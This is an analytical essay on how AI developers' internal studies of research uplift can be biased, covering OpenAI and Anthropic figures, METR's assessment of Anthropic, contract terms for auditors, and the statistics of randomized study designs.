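# Making AI Developers' Internal Uplift Studies Credible: Preregistration, Auditor-Assigned Treatment and Checks on the Data

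## What developers' uplift studies claim and where they can go wrong

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use those models to help build the next ones. Their researchers delegate coding, debugging and monitoring training runs to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Uplift studies try to measure how much this helps. Uplift is the change in a person's output or speed caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative such as no AI or last year's model. Acceleration is the change in the pace of a company's whole research effort, and it can be much smaller than the uplift on single tasks.

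The pace of AI research matters to people outside the companies because if new models arrive twice as fast, governments and safety researchers have half as long to examine each one. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were. But the companies hold most of the evidence. A developer picks what to measure, measures it on its own staff and decides what to publish. An auditor, meaning an outside body that controls or checks parts of a study without running it, could make the results easier to believe. Which parts need an auditor depends on how the study produces its estimate.

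### From tasks to a number

A before-and-after comparison is an obvious but poor way to estimate uplift. Over the same period, a company may have bought more computing power, hired better people or moved to easier projects, and any of these would speed up the work without help from AI. Comparing heavy users of AI with light users can also mislead, because the most productive researchers may adopt new tools first.

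A randomized study gets around both problems. It randomly assigns each task or person to the treatment arm, which gets the AI system under study, or to the comparison arm, which gets the alternative. With enough tasks or people, the two arms will be roughly alike in task difficulty, in workers' skill and in everything that nobody thought to record. A difference in the outcome then comes either from the AI system or from chance.

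Statisticians use a confidence interval to show how much luck could have affected a result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, quotes one in a July 2026 note on researcher uplift. When ten open-source developers in a METR trial could use AI, they added more lines of code per completed change, by a factor with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. The whole interval is above 1, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the interval is so wide that the true factor could be modest or large.

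The width of an interval like this depends on two measures of scatter. The standard deviation describes how much single tasks differ from one another. The standard error describes how much the estimated difference between the arms would vary across repeats of the study. A 95% interval usually extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For task times, analysts often use logarithms, because a few very long tasks would otherwise dominate the average. A difference between logarithms translates back into a ratio of times (a difference of 0.69 is a factor of 2). On the log scale, the interval from 1.22 to 2.57 runs from 0.20 to 0.94, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.19.

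None of this protects against bias, which is error in the same direction every time. If a study assigned all the easy tasks to the new model, running ten thousand tasks would produce a very narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, 2026, gave what Fortune (2026) described as an unusually detailed picture of how far automation has gone inside a leading AI company. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents across the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, whereas before June they had run for less time than the humans worked. Experiments per active experimenter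 reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. On tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, at several levels of difficulty.

None of these numbers measures uplift. Spending and running time are inputs, and an agent that runs all night and produces nothing usable still adds more than a workday to the total running time. The number of experiments is closer to a measure of output, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the period, and researchers with more computing power can run more experiments whether or not an agent helps them. The success rate doesn't account for how long the researcher would have needed alone or how much time the researcher spent steering the agent. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved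 at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also warns that the overall pace of progress will probably not keep up with these metrics, because the tasks AI does worst take up more of researchers' effort as automation advances, and computing power may become a tighter limit too. The company still finds the figures consistent with an internal impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That is a fair reading of several rising curves, but without a comparison arm there is no way to tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

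A November 18 follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), also covers how researchers divide their time and what they think of the tools. Using OpenAI's figures, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a survey of 130 employees in March, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model multiplied their output by 4, and Anthropic thinks the real number is a bit lower. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but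 not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These figures can all be true because they measure different things, namely merged code, employees' estimates of their own output, and the speed of research.

### Why a faster task is not a faster company

Kwa's note contains a formula for the step from coding speed to a researcher's total output. The assumptions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them, but the formula makes the issue easy to see. Divide a researcher's time into coding and everything else (thinking, writing, talking to colleagues). Let β be the share of time that went to coding before AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other. If AI speeds up only the coding, and the researcher then divides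 the day in the best possible way, total output rises by the factor

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Take a researcher who spends half the time coding and whose coding becomes 4 times faster, so β = 0.5 and g = 4.

At σ = 0 the two kinds of work cannot substitute for each other, so every project needs them in fixed proportion. Ten hours of work used to consist of five hours of coding and five hours of other work. The coding now takes an hour and a quarter and the other work still takes five hours, so the uplift is 10 divided by 6.25, or 1.6. Even infinitely fast coding would only raise the uplift to 2, because the five hours of other work would remain.

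At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is g^β, so the uplift here is the square root of 4, or 2. The researcher still spends half the day coding and produces four times as much code. The extra code partly makes up for the unchanged amount of thinking, for instance by allowing more experiments with less thought behind each. With σ = 2 the uplift would be 2.5. So even if a study accurately measures a fourfold uplift on coding tasks, the researcher may get 60% more done, twice as much, or somewhat more than that, depending on σ. Kwa treats the right value of σ for AI research as unknown.

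The company's pace also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed of research varies as labor speed to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays fixed, an uplift of 1.6 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.3, and an uplift of 2 by about 1.46. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. For the half-time coder at σ = 1, that would require coding some 12 times faster than before. At σ = 0, no speed-up of coding would be enough. The exponents are a guess, and different ones would change all these figures, but the speed-up on tasks would still be larger than the speed-up of the company's research.

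A twentyfold speed-up also adds little to progress if nobody would have spent the hours to do the task without AI. Kwa lists examples from METR's own work, including a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

### Reasons to report high and reasons to report low

High uplift figures help a company raise money. A company whose models speed up its own research can argue to investors that its lead will grow, and can make a similar pitch to recruits and to customers for its coding tools. Public targets give companies another reason to report high figures. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in the September post it declared the goal reached, "according to our measurements".

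Safety policies, by contrast, give developers a reason to report less uplift. Anthropic estimates that AI systems which improve themselves may start to become an issue at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE. In August 2026 the company judged that it had not reached that threshold, though with less confidence than before. A company that admits to crossing such a threshold can expect pressure to add safeguards or slow down, either of which would take time and money, so a figure just under 2 is convenient. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)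 includes one for automated AI research that was updated since the previous edition.

This does not prove that either company distorted a number, and both published caveats that weaken their own headline claims. But it is hard for readers to know whether to adjust a developer's figures up or down, because a company may want a high number for its investors and a low one for its risk report. It can often get both without saying anything false by choosing different quantities to report.

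A low result is probably easier for a developer to arrange than a high one, because a weak study is enough. Too few tasks and careless time records produce a wide interval, and the developer can then write that it found no clear evidence of a doubling. It could write this about an interval from 1.22 to 2.57, even though that interval is also consistent with an effect well above 2.

### Where a study can bend

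A developer can influence a study's result through its design, before collecting any data. It can get a large effect by comparing its newest model with no AI at all and picking coding tasks, or a small one by comparing it with last month's model on work that is mostly thinking. The choice of participants also affects the result. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", even those who manage projects or build infrastructure. That is defensible, but a narrower definition would give a different average. The control on these choices is preregistration, a dated, unalterable record of the study's hypotheses and methods made before anyone knows the outcomes.

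Task assignment can also bias a study. Researchers who choose which tasks an agent gets will give it the ones that suit it. Randomization prevents this only if nobody can tamper with the draw. A team that runs its own random number program can rerun it until the split looks favorable, and a researcher who knows that the next task will go to the old model can hold back a promising one. The auditor should therefore make the draw, and do so only after the researchers have submitted their tasks.

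Attrition, the loss of tasks or people from a study after assignment, can bias a comparison even when the assignment was fair. If researchers with the older model give up on their hardest tasks, only the easier ones remain in the comparison arm, so its average time falls and the new model looks less useful than it is. Missing outcomes can also distort results outside randomized studies. OpenAI's success rates, for example, exclude cases with an uncertain outcome, and agents may do worse on work that is hard to judge. A study should therefore account for every task that entered it, keep each task in its assigned arm, and follow a rule for missing outcomes that was set before they occurred.

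Measurements are most likely to go wrong when people judge their own speed. Developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%, which is a reason not to rely on a survey median of 4. Automatic measures can also mislead. Line counts can overstate output because AI systems may write more lines of code for the same function. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether its agents had succeeded, so the grader may miss some of the same errors they do. Participants will also usually know which model they have, and an enthusiast may stop timing a little early when using the new one. The remedy is to define the outcome beforehand, take it from system records where possible, and add spot checks, which compare a sample of study records with independent evidence of what happened.

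Kwa's treatment of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code shows how far analysis alone can move a result. With half of research time spent on coding and σ = 1, the rise implies an uplift of 2.83. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, plausible settings give 2.33 to 2.66. If AI-written code also takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the range drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa published all of these estimates and settled on about 2.5, but a company that preferred one of them could have published only that one. An analysis plan, the part of the registration that fixes outcomes, exclusions and statistical methods, removes most of that freedom. Ideally the plan is written as runnable code, which the auditor can then run on the raw data, meaning the records as the original systems first captured them.

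Developers also choose what to publish. In the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reported, agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A developer could publish either figure alone and still be accurate, though in this case readers got both. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. The safeguard is to agree before the study begins that the main result will be published whatever it is, and to register the study publicly so that a missing result is easy to notice.

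Neither OpenAI's September post nor the press accounts of Anthropic's code count, survey and August risk report mention outside registration, outside assignment or an audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check on these claims. It reviews internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the key parts of that evidence. None of these accounts reports an internal acceleration study with outside registration or assignment, though a frontier developer may have published one elsewhere.

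## Agreeing the auditor's powers before the study

An auditor can check only what a developer lets it see. Developers that open their records to outsiders usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. That influence should be limited before a study starts, because once the results are in, the developer knows which of the auditor's powers would hurt it.

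In its assessment at Anthropic, which was not an uplift study, METR ran into most of the problems that a contract for such a study would have to settle.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to its estimate for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI usage. METR's list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in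 which developers meter and sell the use of their models), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. Still, METR got more access than it had expected, including to information it could not have found from outside. For example, it learned when unreleased models became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put those models on the same timeline as the public ones.

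Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor close to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The evidence that outsiders can best examine comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

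That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on the analysts' choices as on chance. METR published the full range of estimates, which is about the best an analyst can do without a plan that predates the data.

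METR compared Anthropic's pace in two periods. Nobody had assigned models to tasks or researchers, as in a controlled experiment, so METR had to judge how much of the change came from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A randomized uplift study would answer a narrower question, but without relying on anyone's guess about hiring.

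### Who controlled the published text

METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR treats this as part of the general approach to transparency it set out in October 2026. It used its right of disclosure by publishing a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

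These gaps affect one of the most important findings in the assessment. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the argument themselves. METR wrote that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

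Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the details could accelerate other AI developers. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same reason in a letter to a committee of the British Parliament. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, also calls the information highly commercially sensitive and accepts that removing it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason is plausible, since measurements from inside a training run could well help a rival, but outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an unfavourable result.

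### Terms to put in writing

An auditor of a randomized uplift study does not need some of what METR had, such as knowledge of how the company trains its models. But it does need several powers that METR lacked, and the contract should state them before the first task enters the study. The developer should publish the contract so that readers know what the auditor could and could not do.

The developer should notify the auditor of every uplift study it begins, including small pilots. Otherwise it can run several and publish only the one it likes. Even if the newest model gives no advantage, one study in 40 will produce a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1 by chance, so a developer that runs 20 studies has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such result. The auditor can keep a public, numbered list of the studies begun, but can never be certain that it is complete. A signed statement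 from a senior executive that the list is complete would help, because leaving out a study would then mean signing something false.

The auditor's control must continue after tasks are randomly assigned, because assigning a task to the older model is no use if a manager can switch the researcher to the newer one when a deadline approaches. The contract should say who may override an assignment (ideally nobody, except in an emergency) and require the developer to log every override. METR's arrangement had no such terms because it didn't involve assigning anything.

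Access to raw data means permission to read the timing logs, the records of which model each researcher used and the history of code changes directly on the systems that store them. A spreadsheet that the developer exports is a poor substitute, because somebody has already chosen which rows to include. The developer should also promise not to delete any data before an agreed date.

Anthropic already offers roughly this kind of access. Under the terms it announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets "employee-like access" and METR publishes the results of its risk assessments. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. For records that are too sensitive even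 for this, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read them on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or that an AI system summarize them. Reading the records on site is much better in an uplift study, because an auditor who sees only a summary has to trust whoever, or whatever, wrote it.

The auditor also needs the right to report refusals and changes of plan. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the matter, and Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping the check. The public knows about it only because METR was free to mention it. A contract can let the developer refuse requests but require the auditor to keep a dated log of every request, refusal and departure from the analysis plan, and to publish the log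 with the result.

Limits on redaction should be easier to agree for an uplift study than they were for METR's assessment, because the result gives less away. A rival might learn a lot from Anthropic's training metrics, and much less from the news that tasks took somewhat fewer hours with one model than with another. So the contract can list what the developer may never remove:

- the main estimate and its confidence interval
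- the number of tasks in each arm, and the number lost after assignment
- every departure from the analysis plan
- the fact that a redaction exists, and whether a conclusion depends on it

The agreement can also list what the developer may always remove, such as descriptions of individual tasks and the code names of models. Disputes will arise over material on neither list, and a confidential reader can help resolve them. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public receive a summarized or redacted report while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators receive the full one. A regulator would be more useful for this purpose than a board member, whose interests are much the same as the company's.

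Finally, the auditor must be able to publish regardless of the result. METR did not always have this right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, which METR published on October 20 under an agreement that predates the new terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to the company's credit, but the veto still weakens the evidence, because readers might never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

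An uplift contract should therefore set a publication date that does not depend on the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, which is fair and also helps the auditor. Two or three weeks would probably be enough for these corrections. The duty to publish should also cover studies that stop early, since a developer that dislikes the first hundred results could otherwise avoid publication by cancelling the rest.

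### How much assurance these terms buy

Brundage and colleagues, who include several METR employees, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organization.

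| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on what the company provides | Peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a fuller view of company-wide risk | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
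| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe audits of a company's safety and security, so they fit an uplift study only loosely. If the developer registered its analysis in advance but then handed the auditor a finished dataset, the study would be at about AAL-1. An auditor who assigns the treatment and has access to the raw data doesn't have to take the company's word for those parts of the study, and this is most of the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The rest is breadth, which a single study cannot provide. Spot checks reduce the auditor's reliance on the company's word a little further.

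None of these controls comes close to AAL-4. The developer runs the systems that write the logs, and a company willing to forge consistent records in several places could probably fool its auditor. The controls work much better against ordinary distortions, such as a convenient exclusion or an unreported study.

METR's assessment is harder to classify. It covered far more of the company than an uplift study would, and METR saw a lot of non-public information, which suggests AAL-2. But METR depended on Anthropic to grant each request, and it had no experiment of its own to compare with the company's records.

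An uplift study is in one respect easier to audit than most claims about AI risk. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries that the current enthusiasm for auditors is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't generally make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that safety standards cannot develop out of opaque judgment. The claim that a particular model cuts the hours per task by a particular factor is structured enough for an auditor to verify, though it is not directly a claim about danger.

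### Can an auditor who is there by permission be a real check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared on September 16, after Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but before the October terms and the November assessment. Its most serious objection concerns independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

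Gyges also objects to METR's size and finances. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth cash. It also recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision.

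The objection about size matters less for an uplift study than for the job Gyges had in mind, because a handful of people can audit 200 tasks, while thirty-five cannot watch over a whole company. The financial objection depends partly on how much METR relies on any one company. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it is unlikely to need any one company's tokens to survive. But METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic among the companies that have provided access and tokens, and an evaluator that loses its access to such companies loses much of its work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and accepting free tokens is in some tension with the condition on dependence.

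Personal ties between auditors and companies need rules, and some already exist. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further. They would require disclosure of financial relationships, impose cooling-off periods on people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and set standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

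An auditor that depends on a company's permission can still criticize it in public, as METR has done. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. In November, METR contradicted the company again over its early warning threshold. However, we cannot tell from this record whether METR softened or left out other criticism, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

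This last problem is the hardest to solve by contract. The main argument for voluntary access is that, for now, the alternative is less information. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the assessment at all, and also urges Congress to obtain the full version. The case for voluntary access is somewhat stronger for an uplift study. If the study is on a public list and the developer throws the auditor out halfway, everyone can see that the study is unfinished. And if outsiders can later reproduce the random draw and rerun the published analysis, they have less need to trust the auditor's character. Still, no contract can make a developer begin a study it would rather not run.

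That would take a law. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "lack of statutory powers for model access" and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the country's rules. In the United States, Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but that pledge alone does not settle what an auditor may see or publish.

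The committee has already run into this difficulty. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and White declined on December 4. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial sensitivity may be a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

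## Choosing a study design that works inside an AI company

Even if an AI company accepts all these terms, the study still depends on the company's researchers. They have to submit their real work and use whichever tool they are randomly assigned, possibly for weeks, although most already rely on AI every day. METR ran into this problem with open-source programmers. Its first experiment, in early 2025, produced a clear result, but by the second, which began that August, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR came to distrust its data.

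### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

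The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting 39% less time and machine learning specialists 38%.

The result is dated because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, but the design is still useful. Developers defined each task before randomization, so AI could not inflate the outcome by producing wordier code or splitting one job into three. METR used their forecasts as a measure of each task's difficulty to reduce the noise in the estimate. The outcome measure was the weak part of the design because the developers reported their own hours.

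The trial also measured the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it, because developers could choose not to use the tools if they didn't expect them to help. The effect of being allowed is usually more useful for a company to know, since it can give its staff a model but can't make them use it well.

### Why refusing to work without AI biases the result

The second experiment still assigned AI access at random but cut the pay to $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called its data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The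 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to speed-up factors of about 1.22 and 1.04.

Neither estimate is clearly different from no effect, and METR thinks they are probably too low. In its survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI makes no difference to five of them and makes the other five three times as fast. Averaged on the log scale, the speed-up is the square root of 3, or 1.73. If the developer submits all ten, the coin flip will tend to put some of each kind in each arm. Over many such developers, the estimated speed-up will be about 1.73.

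But the developer knows that the coin may assign a task to be done without AI, so they submit the five tasks where AI makes no difference and only one of the five where it helps. They do the other four with AI outside the study. The average speed-up on the six submitted tasks is the sixth root of 3, or 1.20. The coin flip is still fair and the two arms are still alike, but both now contain few of the tasks on which AI helps most. Recruiting more developers who behave this way would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.20.

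The same thing happens with people. A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, and those who decline to join the study probably gain the most from AI. The pay cut probably made this worse, though METR attributes most of the problem to developers expecting more from AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and offers some support for this explanation. It found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. AI therefore seems to help more on the tasks that developers had most reason to withhold. The evidence is weak, because TFD tried several cut-offs, chose one that gave a large difference and did not estimate the uncertainty. TFD also made a rough guess at the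 missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favor a high number, and got 20%. The withheld tasks left no data, so nobody can do much better than guess.

Self-reported figures are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. The median reported change in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. Developers in the 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed, so we can't use the survey to determine how much the experiment underestimated the speedup.

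An AI company could therefore compare work done with and without AI, randomize correctly, and still get too low a figure for its risk report. An auditor inside the company can at least estimate the size of the problem by comparing the submitted tasks with all the work the researchers did during the study.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

One developer in METR's second study avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. If a coin flip decides whether the developer can use AI, submitting such a task adds nine hours of work on average. Suppose instead that the coin decides between the newest model and an older one, and that the newest model makes the work 1.2 times as fast. The task then takes either 2 hours or 2.4 hours, so submitting it adds 12 minutes on average, and few people will rearrange their work to avoid that.

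Comparing the newest model with an older one, rather than with no AI, also saves the company time. If a typical task takes four hours with the newest model, doing 100 tasks with the older one would take researchers an extra 80 hours. Doing them without AI would take an extra 800 hours if the threefold speed-up in METR's survey were right. A company racing to release its next model might accept an extra 80 hours, but probably not 800.

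Some bias will remain, because a speed-up of 1.2 is an average and the older model may fail completely on some tasks. Researchers will still be tempted to keep those tasks out of the study, which would again make the new model look less useful than it is.

METR has piloted a comparison of two models in which nobody can withhold tasks, because everyone does the same one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (one that trains an existing model further on new data) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

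With this method, METR fixed the time and measured how far people got, whereas studies usually time how long people take to reach a set result. A hard task therefore can't drag on for weeks or drop out of the data because nobody finished it.

However, the speed-up then depends on the target chosen. Suppose people with the older model make nearly all their progress in the first five of eight hours. They would then reach a slightly lower target in 5 hours instead of 8. If people with the newer model still needed about 4.4 hours to reach it, the speed-up would drop from 1.8 to about 1.1, although neither model had changed. A study of this kind should publish the whole curve for each model, or at least the speed-up at several targets.

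The choice of task matters even more. A better model should help a lot with speeding up a script, because running time is easy to measure and an AI agent can test one change after another. Choosing a research direction is a very different kind of work, and the effect on one task can't be taken as the average effect across everything researchers do. METR presents the exercise as a pilot, in a series of notes that get less review than its research posts. The pilot does show that people will accept random assignment between two models for a day's work.

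Inside a company, fixed tasks also waste labor. If twenty researchers each spend eight hours speeding up the same script, the company pays for 160 hours of work and gets one faster script. That may be acceptable once or twice a year, for instance to check whether a result from ordinary work also holds on a shared task.

### A study with 200 tasks

Suppose a study combines the two-model comparison with tasks from ordinary work. Twenty researchers at an AI company submit 200 tasks, and the auditor randomly assigns 100 to the newest internal model and 100 to a model one year older. The study measures active human hours per task, which include the time a researcher spends instructing the model and checking and fixing its work, but not the time the model works alone. The true speed-up is 1.2, though nobody in the study knows this.

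Some of METR's developers reported that they would start an agent on one task, do something unrelated while they waited, and then couldn't tell how much time the first task had taken. Counting active hours deals with this problem because they are easier to define, but it leaves out delay. If the newest model works alone for two days on something the older model does in one, the study will count only the human effort.

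The analysis uses the logarithms of the task times, which have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then

0.9 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.127

The logarithm of 1.2 is about 0.182. If the estimate equals the true value, the 95% confidence interval is 0.182 ± 1.96 × 0.127, or −0.067 to 0.432. As a ratio, the interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.54.

So the study could correctly estimate a speed-up of 1.2 and still leave open whether the new model helps at all. Estimates also vary by chance, and with these figures a study has only about a 30% chance of producing an interval entirely above 1. METR's estimate for its ten returning developers, which had roughly the same precision, converts to a speed-up of 1.22 with an interval from 0.92 to 1.61.

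More tasks would help, but slowly:

| Total tasks | 95% interval if the estimate is 1.2 | Chance that the interval lies entirely above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.94 to 1.54 | 30% |
| 375 | 1.00 to 1.44 | 50% |
| 765 | 1.06 to 1.36 | 80% |
| 800 | 1.06 to 1.36 | 82% |

Researchers usually aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect, which here takes about 765 tasks. The same twenty researchers would each have to do 38 tasks instead of ten. Alternatively, a large AI company could recruit 77 researchers to do ten tasks each.

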